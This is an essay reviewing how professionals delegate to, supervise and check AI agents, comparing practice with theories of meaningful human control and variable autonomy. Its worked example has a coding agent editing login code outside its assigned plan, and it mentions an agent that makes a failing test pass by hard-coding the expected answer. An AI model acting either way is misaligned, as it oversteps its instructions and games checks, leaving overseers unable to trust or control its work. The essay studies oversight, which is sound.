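# How professionals share control with AI systems, and how their practice compares with theories of meaningful human control

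## Handing over, taking back and checking: the basic ideas

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work share control with it by deciding which tasks to give it, when to step in and how closely to check the result. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same decisions in cockpits, control towers and power plants since the mid-twentieth century. The decisions now arise in ordinary office work, largely because of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, argues that as agents take on more work, human involvement shifts toward deciding what to delegate, when to intervene and what to check. Two bodies of theory bear on how people should make these decisions. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to human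 reasons and that someone be responsible for it. Variable autonomy concerns systems whose independence can change during operation.

Imagine a developer at a company that sells train tickets. Her habits match those reported in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. (To "vibe code" is to let an AI write software with little review.) The developers in the study plan before any coding starts, give agents straightforward, well-described tasks, and check the results.

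One morning, a software developer has to add a date filter to the page where customers see past bookings and change how the system issues refunds. She gives the filter to a coding agent, with a written plan that lists the files to change. She does the refunds herself because a mistake there would send money to the wrong people. The agent asks permission to run the automated tests, and she agrees. Half an hour later she sees it editing the login code, which is not in the plan. She stops it and finds that it was responding to a failure in an unrelated test. She fixes that test herself and restarts the agent. In the afternoon she reviews the finished change. She skims the labels and layout, but checks the date arithmetic line by line and finds that a booking made near midnight lands on the wrong day. The agent fixes the error. She decides to write the time zone code herself the next time a task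 involves it.

### How the decisions depend on one another

Allocation is deciding which tasks the person does and which the AI does. She made hers on trial and revised it when the time-zone error turned up. Switching is moving control between the person and the AI while the work is under way, as she did when she stopped the agent and later restarted it. Verification is checking the AI's work. It is usually a loop in which the AI produces something, the person checks it, and what they find changes the next instruction or the allocation.

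These decisions depend on one another. Suppose the filter would take her an hour to write. Describing it to the agent takes 10 minutes, checking the result takes 20, and there is a one-in-five chance of another 40 minutes of repairs, or 8 minutes on average. Handing it over therefore takes 38 minutes and saves her 22. If the check took 50 minutes, the handover would take 68, and she would do better to write the filter herself, even though the agent would be just as good at the job. This calculation leaves out the errors she misses, so she can always make delegation look quicker by checking less.

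*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Switching between tasks is also part of the trade-off. The developer avoided a longer repair later by stopping the agent at the login code, but she could do that only because she had looked up from her work on the refunds. If she doesn't want to interrupt her own work at all, she has to hand over smaller pieces or check the result more carefully at the end.

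### Fitts's list and its critics

The best-known rule for allocation is a list. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, and one chapter compared people with the machines of the day. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to this:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
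|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
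| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Read literally, the list gives each function to whichever side performs it better. Machines can now do much of what it listed as human strengths. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou had already cited machine learning as an example of inductive reasoning by computer. A coding agent reasons inductively when it guesses the cause of a bug from a few failed tests, and it improvises when it tries something else after a wrong guess.

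Updating the list would not satisfy its critics. Jordan (1963) accepted its facts but objected to comparing people with machines, because once engineers describe a human function in terms that fit a machine, they can build a machine to do it and leave the person out of the design. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) goes further and argues that any method of dividing up tasks fails, because automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The ticket developer's work changed in this way when she gave away the filter. She spent time describing, watching and reviewing instead of writing, and she got less practice at date arithmetic.

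Whether a person or a machine performs better can also depend on the circumstances. In experiments by Ephrath and Young that Bainbridge reports, people controlled a single process better by hand, but the autopilot gave better results in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. A fixed list of what each does better doesn't account for the other things the person is doing at the time.

de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what engineers do automate, which they think it describes well, and not as a recipe for design. They also complain that its rivals, with their talk of teamwork between people and machines, never say whether a given function should be automated. That is a fair complaint. Somebody has to decide this morning who writes the filter, and "make them get along" does not decide it. But the 1951 report itself urged caution about assuming that people could monitor complex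 machines and take over when they broke down, and Fitts later called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". A developer who asks only which side writes better date filters has left the cost of the checking out of the decision.

### Levels of automation

Another response to the list was to stop treating automation as all or nothing. Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, described a continuum from full human control to full system control (recounted in Qasemzadeh, 2026, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*). The later work also separated the stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The level of automation can differ from stage to stage, so a single label such as "semi-autonomous" can hide how control is divided. For example, a coding agent might read every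 file in a project without asking and propose three causes for a bug, but leave the choice of repair to the developer and wait for approval before running anything.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats this as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

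The five roles a user can have are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If an agent is helping with a research report, an operator plans and does the research while the agent offers search terms and summaries. A collaborator splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly. The role chosen at the start can therefore prevent a person from taking over later when they want to.

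### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Once a machine does the work, engineers call the person's job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines this as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer controls the task through its own sensors and effectors. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the job into planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The ticket developer did all of these in a day. She did the programming by writing a page of ordinary English, which is easier to misread than a temperature setting on a boiler.

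A supervisor can oversee a machine's actions at different points. One option is to approve each action before it happens. In debates about autonomous weapons, a person who does this is "in the loop". With agents, approval usually takes the form of a permission prompt, a request to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. Approving each action can prevent harm, but it causes an interruption every time and works only if the person understands what they are being asked to approve.

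Someone who monitors, or is "on the loop", lets the actions go ahead and can stop them. Monitoring involves fewer interruptions, but the person has to notice trouble in time to stop it, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone can read that it is about to do so.

The person can also set limits beforehand, such as which files the agent may touch or how much money it may spend. These limits take no attention during the work, but they cover only the dangers that the person foresaw. The agent can also break a limit that nothing enforces. The developer's list of files was only an instruction, and the agent edited the login code anyway. If she had denied it write access to that code, she would not have needed to glance across the room.

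### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks is still the starting point for worries about supervision. Its argument begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

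Taking over is hard for several reasons. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may control the process like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and people build it only by acting and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who worked by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do this. Takeovers are also likely to happen when conditions are abnormal, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

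Operators also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear by what standard the operator could judge those decisions.

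Not all of this applies to software development. Finished code doesn't change while someone reads it, and tests can check parts of it that no reader would. The half-hour figure comes from displays where almost nothing changes, so it should not be applied directly to a coding agent, which produces a great deal of text. The argument about practice transfers more easily because it depends only on people doing less of the work they may one day have to take back. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

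Automation bias, a separate difficulty, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Even an alert person can show it. For example, a radiologist whose software marks a scan as clear may look at the image more briefly than they otherwise would and miss a small shadow. People can also trust automation too little. Qasemzadeh notes research in which users avoided automation after seeing it make mistakes, and other work in which they became more willing to use it once they could adjust its output even slightly. The rate at which people accept a system's output is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

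### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews and surveys are the easiest way to learn why people divide work as they do. Only the developer can explain that she kept the refunds herself because they involved money. But these methods record what people say they do, and Sheridan urged researchers to monitor what people actually do throughout their whole day. The difference matters most for checking, since a developer may sincerely report reviewing every change without realizing how quickly she read the tenth. Automation bias is particularly hard to report because the person who has it feels that the check was adequate.

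Observing people at work narrows that gap. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) combines interviews with a 40-minute coding session on a task that each participant had prepared. Before the session, the interviewer asks how participants usually review an agent's output, so the researchers can compare the answers with what participants then do. Most rare failures will not occur in so short a session, and people may be more careful when someone is watching.

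Usage logs cover far more work and do not depend on memory, but they do not record why people acted as they did. An approval two seconds after a prompt might come from an expert who recognised a harmless command or from someone who did not read it. Qasemzadeh makes the same point about interventions, which may be rare because users were content with the output or because they had little opportunity to step in.

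In an experiment, Qasemzadeh randomly assigned people to register for exams by hand, with an editable suggestion from the system, or with the system choosing the whole configuration, and analysed the 160 who began the task. The two groups with help generally finished faster, made fewer errors and gave up less often than those working by hand. They also intervened fewer times, though the share of people who intervened at all did not differ significantly. The lower number of interventions is partly due to the design, because users in the most automated group could only accept, reject or choose again, while those working by hand could edit every field, and each edit counted as an intervention.

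Exam registration is also a small task with known rules. Sheridan and Hennessy saw the same trade-off four decades earlier. They noted that small laboratory tasks may miss critical conditions, large simulations are expensive and need trained participants, and real workplaces don't allow experimental control. But without experimental control, it is hard to measure the catch rate, which is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a check stops. Calculating it requires knowing how many there were to find, and in an experiment the researcher can plant a known number.

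## What the theories require

A high catch rate would show that the ticket developer's review works, but not how much control she should have over the agent or who should be accountable for the errors she misses. Meaningful human control, the theory that deals most directly with both questions, came out of a dispute about weapons.

### From weapons to office work

In 2013 Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. He wanted the effort to centre on a definition of "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Wood, 2026). By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

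The phrase "meaningful human control" covered several worries. Machines might be unable to tell civilians from soldiers, or to judge how much force a target justified. Some people thought it wrong for a machine to decide who dies, however good it became at deciding. And there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible for a mistaken strike.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 (2023 version), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than "meaningful human control". Weapons must therefore be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on their status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, and the word "appropriate" lets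 the amount of judgement vary with the weapon and the mission, whereas a requirement for control over each individual attack would allow much less variation.

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the campaigners' phrase as subjective and ambiguous. By 2025 the UN expert group was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines wording from both sides. Wood suspects that some states had begun to find the older phrase too political. Researchers have also applied the idea to medicine, driving and hiring, where people also hand serious decisions to machines.

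### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most widely used account of what makes control meaningful. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who knows he should help someone in trouble outside but cannot leave the house fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may meet that condition but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss their own method, so they cannot blame the coin for the result.

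Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. They therefore turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two conditions, tracking and tracing, that apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and equipment.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons and facts relevant to the situation. A record of good results is not enough, because the condition also depends on how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees a player win the final on television and concludes that he is this year's champion. He is, but the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Her belief is true and reasonable, but she does not know that he is the champion, because she would have believed the same thing if he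 had lost this year.

A classifier that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies tracks wolves only if, across a wide range of settings, it would output "wolf" if the animal were a wolf and something else if it were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that sorted its pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A coding agent has the same defect if it makes a failing test pass by writing the expected answer into the program, which then returns the right result for that one input without computing it.

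A system can sometimes meet the tracking condition without being made more capable. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could arguably still meet it on separate lanes without them, because the few facts the car responds to are the ones that matter there.

The reasons need not be the operator's either. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even when its passenger would like to go faster. The reasons also need not be good ones, so control in this sense is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage, the weapon tracks her reasons and is under her control, even though she is plainly guilty.

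The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers already use tracing for cases like drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The commander who knowingly launches the unlawful attack meets the condition too, since she understands the weapon and knows that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

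The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will take it. The commanders might accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone acts in good faith. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this case is one. The same split could easily occur in legal work, if a software company knows how often its research tool invents a citation, while the lawyer using it knows that she answers for the brief but trusts the tool.

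A person can also be blamed despite having had too little control to deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. An organisation that worries only about gaps may create a crumple zone by naming a person to sign everything off.

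Users also have duties. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally defer to in an emergency but can override. Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check for them, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a later collision that he could not prevent. Designers must not make this check unduly difficult. If they do, and the pilot has done all he could, responsibility traces back to them.

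### Why pressing a button does not settle the matter

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two defence analysts, imagine an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Nothing happens unless the operator presses, but the operator cannot shape what happens, because they lack the information to judge when the light should come on and have no option except to press. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person with information and options may still be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

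*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) describes the common military requirement that an operator be "in the kill chain", and reports that critics found it far too loose. The operator knows only what the system displays, must decide quickly, and tends to accept what the machine proposes. The requirement is also somewhat self-defeating, because armies use these systems precisely when a full human assessment would take too long. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that a person who merely sits beside a system does not control it when it works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities. The literature added the word "meaningful" for this reason.

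A permission prompt is this kind of button. It gives the ticket developer control only if she understands the command and has a usable alternative to pressing "yes".

Pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link from a controller to a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with the tracking condition, under which control depends mainly on how far the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. If a legislature lowers a speed limit, every car whose software follows the law slows down, even though no legislator is driving. By this standard, the legislature has more control over the cars than a dozing passenger with a foot near the brake.

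### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to work out which features engineers would have to build into a system to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. The group, which includes van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, illustrated these features with two imagined systems. One is a car that can complete a trip by itself but requires the driver to stay alert and take over on request. The other scores job applicants' video interviews from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and passes on everyone above a threshold set by the employer. Neither the applicants nor the employer receives an explanation of the scores.

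The system should have an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations and stay inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads, traffic and weather in which their automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought to do, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but should not be. For the hiring system, the relevant reasons might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. These can conflict, so somebody has to write down the domain and discuss it with the people affected, and they may conclude that AI is unacceptable for the job. Moral limits are the hardest to enforce in software, and their boundaries will stay unclear because people disagree about them.

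People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. If a driver believes that the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, neither is in control. In hiring, words such as "creativity" and "teamwork" need to mean the same thing to the applicant, the employer and whoever trained the scoring software.

The property with the most direct use at work concerns the match between a person's ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others. Written as an inequality, it is

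ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver who gets a warning at the last second has full authority to take the wheel but almost no ability to use that authority. Similarly, giving a manager the final say over hiring does not satisfy the rule if she signs off on the scores without engaging with the candidates. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people should not serve as an ethical or legal "scapegoat", a concern close to Elish's.

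Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design, deployment or use should be aware of that responsibility when making it. An investigator should also be able to start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions that led to it, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this demand is stricter than the original tracing condition, which could be met if a suitable person existed, even if nobody could identify them from the evidence. In a large organisation, many people and technologies contribute to each result, which makes it hard to trace the result back to the decisions behind it.

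In their view, a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and having all four does not guarantee that it is.

### Calvert's nine principles

By 2025 there were several competing frameworks, most of them specific to weapons or cars. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles for any autonomous system from a review of work in defence, driving and healthcare and of five related approaches, such as certifying both machines and their operators.

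| Principle | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Distinguishing people far from the operation, such as designers and regulators, from those close to it, such as users |
| Tracing | Having at least one person with the knowledge and ability to act, who understands their own moral position |
| Tracking | Making the system respond to human reasons and intentions, and letting people contest its performance |
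| Integrated system | Considering the technology, the organisation and its governance together, including how they interact |
| Design and evaluation | Using the concept to design new systems and to assess those already in use |
| Distal and proximal updating | Improving control through deliberate changes from outside, and through what the user or the machine learns on the job |
| Co-creation | Involving a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation |
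| Joint control | Being explicit about the roles of person and machine, including when the person intervenes |
| Redundancy | Building in safeguards in case control fails, depending on how serious the consequences would be |

The developer in the ticket example has proximal control because she is close to the agent. The example left out the people with distal control, who are the manager who chose the agent, the company that trained it and the authority that regulates refunds. Each of them can change how much control the developer has. If the manager doubles her workload, her reviews will get shorter whatever her intentions.

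In Calvert's rather hopeful account of updating, users get better at exerting control as they gain experience. This fits the developer, who learned from the midnight bug. Bainbridge's operators got worse at it, so the principle probably holds only with deliberate practice or training.

Calvert notes that the theory did not include redundancy. Redundancy adds to the theory because tracking and tracing describe what it means for a system to be under control but offer little help when control is lost.

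Calvert found no framework for applying the concept explicitly in healthcare, and says this is because a clear human controller is always in charge. That seems right for a surgical robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements. It is less convincing for software that recommends diagnoses, since the argument about the button was that having someone in charge does little to establish meaningful control. *Many roads lead to Rome* (2022), an interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical decision support, had already applied tracking and tracing to that setting. It interprets tracking to mean that such systems would have to adjust their behaviour in response to moral or factual input.

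### Variable autonomy

The principles so far could all apply to an arrangement that never changes. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) think that any fixed arrangement is a problem, whether a person approves every step, supervises or stays out of the loop. They think the system's autonomy should be able to change during the work because the conditions that determine the right amount of human involvement also change.

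Designers of such a system have to decide what can be adjusted: its permissions (the actions it may take by itself), its obligations (the tasks it has to do), or its capabilities (such as access to information or to other agents). They also have to decide who may make the change. In a human-initiative system only the person can, while in a mixed-initiative system the machine can as well. The change may be made in steps or along a continuous scale, at the design stage or during operation, and for pre-emptive or corrective reasons. When the ticket developer stopped her agent at the login code, she made a corrective change on her own initiative. An agent that paused by itself on reaching the payment code and asked her to take over would be making a pre-emptive one.

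In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers and found variable autonomy under several names, including "adjustable", "sliding" and "adaptive" autonomy. They define it as a strategy that varies a robot's level of autonomy during operation as the context changes. A rescue robot, for instance, might follow a remote operator's commands while the connection is good and act by itself when the signal drops. Variable autonomy differs from shared control, in which the person and the machine work on the task at the same time and the level of autonomy may never change.

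Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy secures accountability, responsibility and transparency because it cannot work without them. Before control can pass between parties, somebody has to define who may transfer what, to whom and under which conditions. Everyone can then know in advance what they must do to prevent harm, which is responsibility in the forward-looking sense, and investigators can later establish who did what, which is accountability. A person needs the right information at the right moment to take over, so designers have to make the system transparent to that person. In at least some models, robots also performed better when a person could change the level of autonomy at any point.

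Their test case is the Apple Card. In 2019 customers complained that the card's algorithm, which Goldman Sachs supplied, gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Apple's staff could only reply that the algorithm had decided, and applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that with variable autonomy, a trained representative would have had the access and authority to take over a contested decision, explain it and correct it.

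The case supports part of the argument. It would be absurd for a person to approve every credit limit, but sensible for one to take over the disputed ones. But most of the fix is a good appeals process, which a bank could run without changing the software's autonomy. The wider argument also describes what careful designers would do, and not all designers of adjustable systems are careful. For example, a coding agent with a slider for how often it asks permission has variable autonomy, but it may keep no record of who moved the slider or why.

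### Who answers when control moves

Methnani and colleagues offer variable autonomy as a way to achieve responsibility, whereas Reinmund and colleagues ask how anyone can use it responsibly, and in particular who should be accountable when control may shift unexpectedly. Their example is a care robot that helps older people take their medication. It might only remind one person but do far more for another with dementia. Someone could miss a dose if the robot has too little autonomy at the wrong moment, or lose their independence if it has too much. Very few studies had connected variable autonomy with responsibility, and Reinmund and colleagues' review found no qualitative evidence of what it is like for people to use such robots.

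Explicit roles answer the question only partly, because a person can be given authority over a system instantly but needs time to become able to control it. Bainbridge's operators came in early to get a feel for the plant before taking charge of it, and a driver who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the road. The inequality from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggests that responsibility should not pass to the person until they have that ability, which leaves it with the people who designed the handover or decided to rely on it. A log entry recording that the machine returned control two seconds before a crash is therefore not enough to show that the driver was to blame.

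Methnani and colleagues recognise much of this difficulty. They warn that a person may not respond to a request to take over, and that assuming they will do so immediately in a high-risk situation can cause the whole system to fail. They would let the machine compare the consequences of waiting with those of carrying on, and keep or take control when the person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. This may well be safer, but it also means the machine sometimes decides who is in charge, so whoever sets the rules for that decision takes on much of the responsibility.

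### Controlling a machine before it acts

Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda disagrees. He thinks commanders remain in control even if no operator takes part in the attack, provided they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to weigh every relevant factor does not ensure that they can. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it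 off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained.

Wood gives the fullest defence of control exercised beforehand, arguing that people can limit in many ways what a weapon could do, even if nobody can guide or recall it after launch. For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can limit its range or have it switch itself off after an hour. They can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, and give it a list of markings that identify what it must never attack. Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms to distinguish the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from the "firing loop", in which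 the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop. Soldiers who fire long-range artillery or lay anti-tank mines are in the same position, and few would say that they have no control over their weapons.

Wood also argues that a person can take part in every decision without controlling any of them. For example, an analyst may approve every strike that a decision-support system recommends by deferring to the system. Wood calls such a system "will-offloading", in contrast to a "will-extending" system, whose user has thought through the task in advance and uses the machine to carry it out. By this test, people have better control over some fully autonomous weapons than over some advisory software.

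Wood thinks the tracking condition is too demanding, and gives the example of a thermostat that senses its owner's temperature and keeps the office comfortable for him. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to this reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat but has been forgetful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner lacked control in the respect that mattered. Both sides would blame the owner, so they disagree partly about what to call the failure.

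It matters more in practice where the user could not have foreseen the problem. Wood's defence assumes that users act in good faith, know the machine well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and set narrow limits on where and when it operates. It excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Some coding agents fit these assumptions better than others. An agent that can reach only one folder resembles the weapon with a short range. The comparison fails for an agent with a page of instructions and access to the whole project, like the developer's agent that edited the login code.

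The options for weapons are quite similar to those for agents. Calvert reports three policies proposed by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, called "denied", "supervised" and "boxed" autonomy. These correspond respectively to approving each critical action, monitoring, and setting limits beforehand.

### Is the concept too vague, or a ban in disguise?

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* calls meaningful human control relatively vague and contested in law. Liu and Xu find that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. The usual defence is that some of the vagueness is deliberate, because how responsive a system must be depends on what it does. A care robot, for example, should react more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Lawyers use terms such as "reasonable care" for similar reasons.

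That defence is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't tell a designer how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this a critical question, one that depends on context, and leave it to future work. Some researchers have proposed numerical scores for automated driving, but someone would still have to set a threshold. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count, and people who accept the whole theory can disagree about that. For now, the theory is more useful for identifying bad arrangements than for certifying good ones. A single husky misclassified because of snow in the photo can show that a classifier tracks the wrong thing, but a few correct answers aren't enough to show that it tracks the right one.

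Wood objects that some versions of the requirement are too definite. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that attacks without further human intervention, and control means human involvement in each attack, then no autonomous weapon can ever be under control. The requirement appears to set a condition on using these weapons but in effect bans them. It would also forbid systems that few people object to, such as missile defences that fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

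Some campaigners would agree that the principle implies a ban but deny that they have hidden this. Human Rights Watch has said openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. Others reject Wood's reading of the principle. Heather Roff, who helped Article 36 develop the idea, wrote in 2024 that it was about rules and processes that people create and govern, and had never been an argument for direct physical control. Wood wants to keep the requirement and drop only the insistence that someone exercise control at the moment of attack.

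Companies can create the same kind of hidden ban. A company might let its developers use coding agents only if they check every line as thoroughly as if they had written it. On a task like the date filter, the checking could take as much time as the agent saves. The ticket developer would then have to give up the agent or, more likely, keep using it and sign for checks she had not done.

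## Deciding what to hand over

The ticket developer handed the date filter to the agent and kept the refunds herself before she knew how well the agent would do either. Professionals making such choices report weighing the stakes, whether they could undo a mistake, how easily they could check the work, how well they know the subject, how the AI has done on similar tasks, and whether the task is central to their job. The evidence is much better for some of these criteria than for others.

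### What developers give to agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* gives the fullest list of tasks. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 people who had recently contributed to or followed AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They received 249 replies and analysed 99, all from people with at least three years of professional experience. Because the researchers sought enthusiasts, the respondents' doubts about agents deserve more weight than their praise.

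The researchers counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent. These are some of the results:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
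| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The numbers count mentions in written answers, so a developer who didn't mention documentation counts neither for nor against using agents for it. The results at the top and bottom of the table are still clear. In the middle, some of the disagreement about planning is about how much of it to hand over. Eleven respondents found agents suitable for brainstorming and five did not. One developer preferred to do high-level planning without agents, but said that talking a plan through with one helped him avoid blind spots.

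The researchers collected this data between August and October 2025. Agents have improved a good deal since, so the specific tasks in the table will probably go out of date sooner than the reasons behind them. The range of work developers could hand over was already growing at the time. One respondent said that a few months earlier he had needed to break tasks into small pieces, but the newer models handled larger ones surprisingly well. Another developer used agents to move a project to React, a common library for building interfaces, in three days instead of the two weeks he would have expected, and knew of no bugs afterwards.

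### The reasons behind the choice

The stakes of a task are the most widely supported criterion for deciding whether to hand it to AI. None of the surveyed developers named a high-stakes task as suitable, and only two named security-critical code, while five would keep that work themselves. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that Hila Lifshitz, who studied how management consultants use AI, also puts the criticality of the task first. She would accept automation for repetitive, menial work with little risk.

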